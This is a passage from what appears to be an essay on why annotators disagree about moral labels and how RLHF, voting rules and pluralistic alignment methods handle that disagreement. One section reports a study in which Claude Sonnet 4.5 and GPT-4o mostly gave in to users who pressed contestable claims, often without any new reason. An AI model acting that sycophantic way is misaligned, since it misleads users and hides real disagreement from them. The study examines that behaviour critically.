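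A group resolved its disagreement if everyone finished with the same label. Groups were less likely to do this when more members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a resolution were about 88 per cent lower if everyone in a group cited taste than if nobody did, and about 77 per cent lower for each of the other two explanations. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a text a matter of taste because they had failed to agree about it.

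Groups discussing sarcasm, the more subjective task, were slightly more likely to agree than groups discussing places, but the difference was not statistically significant. A developer therefore cannot assume that people will settle factual questions but stay divided on questions of interpretation.

Discussion also changed why people thought they disagreed. Beforehand, 49 per cent of workers on the places task expected missing context to cause disagreement. Afterwards, only 24 per cent blamed it, and 28 per cent blamed a vague definition. This is a good reason to ask annotators again after discussion why they disagree.

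In a second study, *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a correction written for one social media post also applied to another. They resolved all 48 of their initial differences through discussion. Of these, 13 came from reading or attention errors, 14 from whether the post made a factual claim or expressed something like an opinion, and 21 from other differences in interpretation or background knowledge. Similar success on moral items would not show that the annotators had disagreed only in belief, because discussion can also change attitudes, as in Stevenson's example of public relief. People also give way because they are tired, outnumbered or paid to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers a 50-cent bonus whenever everyone in the group chose the correct answer, which gave a lone dissenter some reason to join the others.

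### Reasons behind the same label

Annotators who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three annotators judged each of 500 moral items, and any two of them gave the same label about 88 per cent of the time. When they called an everyday action morally wrong, they also chose the principles it violated from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two people's choices by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks respect and honesty, the overlap is one third. The overlap averaged 0.42 for everyday actions and 0.27 for judgements of excuses for not doing one's duty.

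The gap between 88 per cent and these overlaps exaggerates the contrast, because annotators have more ways to differ when choosing several principles from ten than when choosing between two labels. Some principles are also similar in meaning. One annotator might describe secretly reading someone's messages as disrespect and another as a violation of freedom, with much the same complaint in mind.

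Still, reasons matter because they suggest whether an annotator would change a label on learning new facts. Suppose Ruth and another annotator both think the parent acted wrongly, Ruth because the child had a right to privacy and the other because the child would be distressed to find out. If the child turns out not to mind, Ruth may keep her label while the other annotator changes theirs, revealing a disagreement that was not visible in their original labels.

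Different annotator choices can also produce the same vote shares. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) studies labels on 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Suppose two of three annotators mark a passage as expressing fear and one marks anticipation. The third annotator may have chosen anticipation instead of fear, or one of the first two may have marked both emotions while the third marked nothing. Each emotion gets the same number of votes in both cases, but only the first case contains two competing readings.

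The two most active annotators gave the same first label to only 42 per cent of the passages but shared at least one label on 62 per cent. A third annotator labelled only 184 passages, and their agreement with one of the others was 0.08 out of 1 when blanks counted as judgements but 0.39 on the passages they had labelled. Developers should therefore record "not wrong", "unsure" and no answer separately.

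Öhman and colleagues also used a dataset in which people rated each emotion from 0 to 3, which let them separate disagreement over whether an emotion was present from disagreement over how strong it was. People disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was, but the spread of ratings among those who detected an emotion was similar across emotions. Moral ratings can likewise separate disagreement over whether the parent did anything wrong from disagreement only over how bad it was. The researchers call such patterns signatures of disagreement, not causes.

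### Whether people's values predict their labels

If moral labels express attitudes, one might expect annotators with similar values to agree more. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *D3CODE* with 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 online comments were, then answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. They sorted people into six clusters by their questionnaire answers. For each cluster and each region, they divided agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

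| Grouping | Agreement within groups | Ratio to agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 0.09 to 0.14 | 1.00 to 1.36 |
| Six clusters by moral values | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.75 to 1.46 |

Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, but only one of the six moral clusters did. That cluster's members gave little weight to purity and moderate weight to the other values. The people who least endorsed the questionnaire's values agreed less with one another than with outsiders. The most cohesive group had an agreement coefficient of only 0.18, so most of the disagreement was between people from the same region or with similar stated values.

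These results are weak evidence about the kind of disagreement. People in different regions may know different things about a slur or a politician, and those are differences in belief. Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" and half used their own, so not everyone was answering quite the same question. The questionnaire can't separate moral beliefs from attitudes either. One of its statements is that everyone should try to comfort people going through something hard. A realist would regard agreement with this as a belief, and an emotivist mainly as an attitude.

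Features of the text explain some disagreement, but not most of it. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) measured the length, complexity, emotional tone and irony of texts that people had labelled for moral concerns or values. These features explained about 18 per cent of the variation in disagreement on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 10 per cent on a similar set of Reddit posts, and 3 per cent on a collection of arguments. Complexity accounted for more than half of the explained variation on Twitter, which suggests that some people differed because the tweets were hard to interpret. The rest of the variation includes slips and differences in knowledge as well as in values.

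A model can also predict that annotators will disagree without predicting each person's label. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tested this on arguments that four people had labelled for the values behind them. Models trained directly to predict disagreement had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80 (1 is perfect). Models that first predicted each person's labels and then compared them scored 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random guessing, which scored 0.51. The comparison is uneven because the researchers balanced the data with paraphrases only for the direct method. They also classed an argument as subjective if even one annotator differed from the rest, so a labelling mistake counted as much as a conflict of values.

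### How the wording of the question matters

Some of the uncertainty about what labels mean comes from the question annotators answer. A developer could ask about the parent in at least three ways.

| Question | What a "yes" expresses | What would make a "yes" incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | A moral judgement | Disputed: a moral fact, for a realist |
| Do you disapprove of it? | The annotator's own attitude | A slip, insincerity or poor self-knowledge |
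| Would most people disapprove of it? | A belief about other people | A good poll with the opposite result |

Asking annotators "Do you disapprove of it?" is the most direct way to elicit an attitude. If Ruth answers yes and Tom answers no, both answers can be true, since each describes only the annotator's own attitude. Their attitudes may still clash, but a developer who trains a model to give the one "correct" answer has misunderstood the question. The wording should also let Tom say whether he approves of what the parent did or just doesn't mind it.

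An annotator who answers "Would most people disapprove of it?" is stating a belief. Ruth and Tom might both answer no, because they know that many parents check their children's phones, and still disagree about the parent. People are not always good at such estimates. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, workers predicted, before discussing their labels, whether most people would agree with them. On a measure where guessing gives 50 per cent, they scored 61 per cent on the places task and did no better than chance on the sarcasm task.

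"Is it wrong?" is the most natural question to ask annotators but the hardest to interpret, because realists and emotivists disagree about whether the answer expresses a belief or an attitude. The wording doesn't settle which of them is right, and adding "in your opinion" doesn't help, because people have opinions about facts too.

Asking all three questions would be more useful than choosing one. An annotator who says that the action is wrong and that most people would disapprove, but who doesn't personally disapprove, is probably reporting a social standard and is clearly not just guessing what the majority thinks.

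### Why a lasting conflict does not prove emotivism

Suppose Ruth and Tom still disagree after they have both repeated their labels, accepted the same description of the family, and listened to each other's reasons. Emotivists would expect this if Ruth and Tom favour different things. Realists can explain it equally well. Ruth may believe that a fifteen-year-old's privacy matters more than a parent's peace of mind, and Tom may believe the reverse. They can hold these conflicting moral beliefs while agreeing about what happened in the family.

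Disagreements about facts can be just as persistent. Two historians can accept every surviving document about a king's death and still disagree about whether somebody poisoned him, though one of them must be mistaken.

A developer also cannot be certain that Ruth and Tom agree on every relevant fact. Ruth may think secret monitoring makes teenagers less willing to ask for help, while Tom thinks it usually keeps them safe. No description of one family would settle this, though research on many families might. If the developer never asks Ruth and Tom about these beliefs, their factual disagreement will look like a basic conflict of values.

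The procedure still supports practical conclusions. Paul's first label was a mistake by his own standards, so the developer can correct it without any theory of ethics. Nadia's labels show that the verdict depends on whether the parent posted the messages, so the developer should add that fact to the item and could write a second version in which the parent did post them. The developer can record the disagreement between Ruth and Tom as a standing conflict and stop attributing it to carelessness. More annotators would give a better estimate of how people divide but would not resolve the conflict.

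Running the whole procedure on a large dataset would take a lot of annotators' time. In *VariErr NLI*, each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items and another 15 hours judging the reasons, with no discussion. At that pace, one person would need about 2,700 hours for the 32,766 stories in the larger part of *Scruples*. It would be more realistic to use a random sample of the items that divide annotators. If annotators still disagreed on 60 out of 200 such items at the end, the share of lasting conflicts among all the divided items would probably be between 24 and 36 per cent. The developer could then train a model on the sample to flag other disagreements that are likely to last, much as Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict disagreement.

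## What the labels are for and what the model does when it must act

Suppose the developer has followed the procedure for the parent item and recorded the split between Ruth and Tom as a lasting conflict. A mother then asks the developer's chatbot whether she may secretly read her son's messages. The chatbot has to respond, even if only by declining to answer, and a record that six people object and four don't doesn't by itself settle how. How the developer should use that record depends partly on why the labels were collected.

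### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot with a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

Annotators may stand in for designers who know what they want but have no time to judge every case. The annotators then answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers tended to reject applicants for the annotation work who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

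Annotators may instead supply evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether most people find a word offensive.

Annotators may also exercise authority on behalf of a population. Their labels then give designers a reason to act, as a vote does whether or not the voters are right, whereas evidence gives designers a reason to believe something. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers consent. Governments do something similar when they create independent agencies to supervise their own conduct. A developer who drops the result whenever it is inconvenient is treating the annotators as advisers and has not consented to their authority.

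Coyne's recommendations for each role can be applied to the parent item as follows.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Does this break our policy? | Against the designers' own labels | Usually one label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, was this wrong? | By agreement between annotators | Usually one label |
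| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people call this wrong? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' labels | The share of votes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot advise parents against this? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' labels | By a procedure that moral argument must justify |

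The ten labels mean something different in each row. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement and the designers think the parent acted wrongly, the four dissenters are mistaken, and would be however many of them there were. If the labels are evidence about a moral fact, at least one side is wrong, and the developer can use majority voting or the Dawid and Skene method to estimate which. If they are evidence about public opinion, the developer should average them, which gives an estimate of 0.6, although with only ten randomly chosen people the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. If the annotators have authority, the developer has a reason to keep each person's labels separate, because a fair procedure may require knowing whose views repeatedly lose.

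The kind of disagreement does not determine which role annotators play. Coyne holds that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators cannot be giving evidence, but this leaves the other two roles open. A developer who concludes that Ruth and Tom disagree only in attitude could let a representative group decide or could follow the company's own view. Coyne lists considerations for and against the second option, extension: companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, and extension keeps responsibility for any harm with them, but it also lets a few designers decide matters that affect the public.

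Authority can also be appropriate where there is a fact. Coyne recommends it for deciding whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, because refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative group could vote on what the chatbot does, but its vote would not change who won. A developer who accepts this recommendation must accept that the group might choose to have the chatbot withhold a plain fact.

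### What happens when the roles are confused

A developer who wants evidence about community standards but removes annotators who disagree with the designers is discarding that evidence, which Coyne calls self-defeat. The Dawid and Skene method raises a subtler problem because it gives extra weight to annotators who tend to agree with the rest. This is sensible if the labels are evidence and these annotators are more accurate, but it is hard to justify if the labels are votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that democratic voting rules are normally anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. The Dawid and Skene method is not anonymous in this sense, so a minority with a consistent moral outlook would get less weight for being a minority.

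Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this instruction didn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Ruth may have labelled the parent's action according to her own views while Tom guessed what the company wanted. Their labels would then conflict even if they agreed completely about the parent. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though nobody has measured how much it contributes.

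The third failure, misattribution, concerns what developers tell the public. A company might screen out every annotator who disagreed with its designers, then say that a representative group chose its chatbot's values. The annotators would then seem partly responsible for harmful replies, even though the company had kept control throughout.

Some roles can be combined. If designers want their chatbot to follow community standards, annotators who report those standards also carry out the designers' wishes. Evidence and authority can also be combined. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because representatives have no independent say if the designers select them for agreement and overrule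 them when they dissent.

### When both attitudes can be satisfied

Even a developer who gives annotators authority may not need to choose between them. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group that cannot agree on a restaurant. The group can split up rather than force a minority to eat somewhere they really dislike. Developers could likewise build several AI systems, one for each country or for each cluster of people who give similar feedback.

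This works when both attitudes can be satisfied at once. A chatbot can help both Ruth and Tom if each cares only about their own child's messages. If Ruth wants no parent to do what Tom is planning, it cannot help both, because giving Ruth a reply she likes does not change the reply Tom gets.

Some decisions also bind everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a government that wants a single system for all its citizens. For the parent item, a company that makes phones for teenagers might have to decide whether the phone alerts its user when a parent opens the messages. It could let each family choose, but it would still have to decide the default and whether the parent or the teenager controls the setting.

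Another difficulty is that the teenager has no say in the reply when his mother asks the chatbot whether she may read his messages. She is the user, and a reply that suits her may go against his wishes. Conitzer and colleagues note that some people whose preferences are hard to collect, such as small children, may need others to represent them. A fifteen-year-old can state his own preferences, but someone has to ask him. If all ten annotators are adults, their labels don't include the view of the person whose privacy is at stake, even if they all agree or the developer carefully models their differences.

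### Majority rule and the choice of a voting method

Majority rule is the obvious way to reach a single policy. On a six-to-four split, the chatbot advises every parent against secret reading. Coyne observes that majority rule is often thought to give even the losers a reason to comply, particularly if a series of votes gives them other chances to win. Whether it does so here depends on who dissents. Everyone wins more often than not if the dissenters change from item to item, but if the same four people always dissent, they never win and have a much better complaint.

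Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, shows that choosing becomes harder when there are three or more options instead of two. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters, who could be annotators ranking three replies, X, Y and Z.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
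| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Three reasonable methods pick three different winners from the same rankings. A Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives Z 25 points, Y 24 and X 20, so Z wins. An instant runoff first eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses every head-to-head contest. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, which makes a cycle. The method ignores the narrowest victory, X's over Y, so Y wins.

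No cleverer method would remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, it cannot meet all of the following conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
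- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Most theorists give up the second condition, which the Borda count violates. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose their rule deliberately, since ordinary RLHF already applies one implicitly.

Later research has identified some of these hidden rules. Halpern and colleagues explain that reducing comparisons to majority labels before fitting a reward model produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the earlier example with replies A (reading was wrong), B (talk to the child first) and C (parents may read whatever they like), the Borda count favoured B. Under the Copeland rule A wins, because six of the ten annotators prefer it to each alternative. A seemingly minor preprocessing step can therefore change the chatbot's advice.

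Halpern and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries, which choose replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat them on average. For the 23 voters, the lottery picks X about 27 per cent of the time, Y 64 per cent and Z 9 per cent. A developer can train a chatbot towards such a lottery without first fitting a reward model. But if one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. The chatbot would therefore give reply A to every parent, which helps the four dissenters no more than a majority vote would.

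Treating labels as votes also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one annotator thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first annotator rates honestly, the average is 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. The median is 6 either way. A developer who tells annotators that their ratings will decide the chatbot's behaviour, as the authority role requires, therefore has more reason to prefer the median.

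### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the majority's preference with the interests of whichever group fares worst. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each of a chosen number of groups.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, refit the models, and repeat until the groups settle.
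3. Find the group to which the chatbot's current replies give the lowest reward.
4. Train the chatbot a little towards that group's preferences, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model, and return to step 3.

In one test, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Standard training of a small language model, GPT-2, produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The new method produced reviews that were positive and short.

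A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. On 50 test prompts, the MaxMin chatbot's replies beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's preferences and 60 per cent by the other's. A chatbot given standard training on the ten-to-one data won 55 and 45 per cent of the time. This comparison favours MaxMin, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have fitted its group models to evenly divided annotators. The gain is smaller over standard training on an even split, which scored 56 and 52 per cent.

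The film reviews are also an easy case, because a review can be both positive and short. Suppose instead that the chatbot can only condemn or defend the parent, and each camp gets a reward of 1 from the reply it prefers and 0 from the other. If the chatbot condemns with probability p, one camp gets p on average and the other gets 1 − p. To make the lower of the two as high as possible, the chatbot should condemn the parent half the time. This holds even if the camps split ninety-nine to one, because the calculation doesn't include their sizes. If both camps value a compromise reply, such as "talk to the child first", at 0.7, always giving that reply raises the lower reward from 0.5 to 0.7.

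Protecting the worst-off group is attractive when a minority has a lot at stake, but the data create some problems for this method. It has to compare how well different groups are doing, whereas comparisons between replies show only how much more a group values one reply than another. The groups also include only people who supplied labels, so teenagers who are missing from the pool cannot be the worst-off group, however badly the policy treats them. And if enough annotators approved of stabbing strangers to form a group, the chatbot would have to accommodate them.

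### Tailoring, matching proportions and stating both sides

A developer can let the chatbot's output reflect the disagreement instead of choosing one reply for everybody. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three ways to do this, and most later research uses its terms.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | On the parent item |
|---|---|---|
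| Steerable | Adopts a specified perspective, such as the user's | Condemns secret reading to Ruth, accepts it to Tom |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Condemns it 60 per cent of the time |
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains both positions to everyone |

Steerable models are useful for people whose values differ from those of the developers or of most annotators. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the developer must decide which perspectives to allow, and that steering by broad categories can stereotype people. Since then, researchers have made tailoring much easier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models for individual users and methods that adapt to a group from very little information. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place a new user within a shared model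 after a handful of choices. They also report calls to limit such tailoring, because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. The objection is more basic on the parent item, where Tom gets permission because he is the kind of person who wanted it, and his child's interests are not considered.

Distributional pluralism suits a model that simulates a population, for example to try out a survey. It is an odd way to give advice, because two mothers in identical situations could get opposite answers, and either could ask again until she got the answer she wanted. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that a model matching a population would repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. A developer must also choose which population to match, and the right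 choice is far from obvious for a chatbot with users all over the world.

Conitzer and colleagues see some merit in varying the answer, since any single answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations on one side. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to do this with a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' votes. Each model is coherent on its own, and the disagreement is between models. A developer can sample from the set, show several outputs together, or let users choose the one that suits them, so the technique can serve all three kinds of pluralism.

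The most natural way to answer the mother's question is probably to state both sides. The chatbot could explain why many people object to secret reading, why others accept it when a parent is worried, and what she might try first. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. They recognise that drawing the boundary around reasonable answers badly produces false balance, where a weak view appears equal to a strong one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but a realist would point out that a popular view can still be wrong.

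The method works best when the answers are compatible. For example, Chua and colleagues discuss the question of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya and "1963" is when Malaysia itself was formed, so a reply that explains both gives everyone what they need. But if the chatbot explains both Ruth's view and Tom's, the mother still has to decide, and Ruth may object to it presenting secret reading as an open question.

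Early systems produced such replies by using several models to represent different communities and another to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. However, better summaries do not help when a system must act instead of talk, as when the teenager's phone must either send the alert or not.

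### Whether assistants bring value conflicts into the open

A chatbot that can state both sides may not do so when a user wants agreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, tested this on two models. They wrote 198 two-turn conversations about health, money, politics, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each, the user first asked for guidance while making a contestable claim, then insisted on the claim without new evidence. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and, whatever the model answers, demands that it "just agree". Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all 198 conversations and GPT-4o received 100. Three independent annotators coded the replies.

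| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Reply openly stated the tension with other views or with the evidence | 30.2% | Not available |
| Changes of position that cited a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The researchers also combined the codes into a score from 0 to 1 for keeping disagreement visible and changing position only for good reasons. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o 0.14. Both scored highest on disputed facts (0.34 and 0.26) and lowest on relationships (0.14 and 0.09), the topic closest to the parent item. If Ruth and Tom each pressed such a chatbot for agreement, both would probably get it. The replies would look diverse across all users, but neither Ruth nor Tom would learn from their own replies that anyone disagreed.

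The study is small, and its design probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Every user pushes back, and every prompt came from the researchers. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user was sometimes the right response. Coders at first disagreed a good deal about why a model had changed its position. The researchers then tightened the coding rules, including a new rule to count unclear cases as giving in. The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so later models may behave differently.

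The coding also raises the issue it was meant to study, because someone had to decide which reasons justify changing one's mind. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their rules favour people who explicitly cite evidence and arguments, and could misclassify those who reason from experience or tradition. They suggest scoring the same conversation under several sets of rules and reporting how much the scores vary.

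### A fixed minimum standard

All these procedures give bad results if every attitude counts. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should exclude some attitudes from the start, however many people hold them. They cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly. A model that matched opinion in those countries would endorse hitting children.

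Their alternative is a fixed minimum standard. An AI system should try to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only within factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They would let it adapt freely to local conventions such as date formats, and to value conflicts where no external test favours one side and both sides respect the standard. It should not help someone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

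One objection is that a standard chosen by experts lacks democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported unjust discrimination, and that ordinary RLHF is hardly democratic either, since it reflects the preferences of whichever people the annotation budget happened to reach. Another objection is that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are the values of one culture. They concede that their defence comes from within a tradition, but argue that each requirement has a test other than popularity. Statements can be checked against reality, and a system's honesty can be checked by comparing its statements with its own internal probabilities.

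These tests exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. The accuracy test excludes the view of a parent who believes, against the evidence, that physical punishment does no harm, but not the view of a parent who accepts the evidence and values obedience more. The two parents illustrate Stevenson's distinction, and only the first has a belief that the facts can correct. The lawfulness test doesn't exclude the second parent's attitude either in the more than 130 jurisdictions where, by Kazeev and Phan's own figures, physical punishment at home is legal. To exclude that attitude, a developer needs a further moral premise about how much a child's welfare matters.

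An external test also cannot show that honesty should come first. Kazeev and Phan rule out an assistant overstating a treatment's benefits to keep a patient taking it, even if the patient does better as a result. Many people would agree, but ten annotators could easily split six to four over it. They would then be disagreeing about the standard instead of the items. Coyne reaches a similar point when asking how to weigh one value against another. Designers could decide that themselves, look for evidence, or let a representative group decide, and they would need a reason for their choice.

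This does not make a minimum standard arbitrary or useless. Every procedure starts from rules it did not produce. An election, for example, cannot decide who may vote in it. Nearly all the annotators who disagreed about the parent would reject stabbing strangers, so a short standard might get much wider agreement than most items do. Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish the standard and their reasons for it, and to let affected people challenge it, which would make the moral judgement visible.

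But a short standard would not settle the mother's question. Where parents may lawfully read a child's messages, Ruth's view and Tom's both meet all of Kazeev and Phan's requirements. The competence requirement favors neither view, because Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal, and the user is the mother. The developer could add a rule protecting teenagers' privacy, which would exclude Tom's view, or leave it out and decide by a vote or some other procedure. Deciding whether to add the rule means answering nearly the same question that Ruth and Tom disagreed about.
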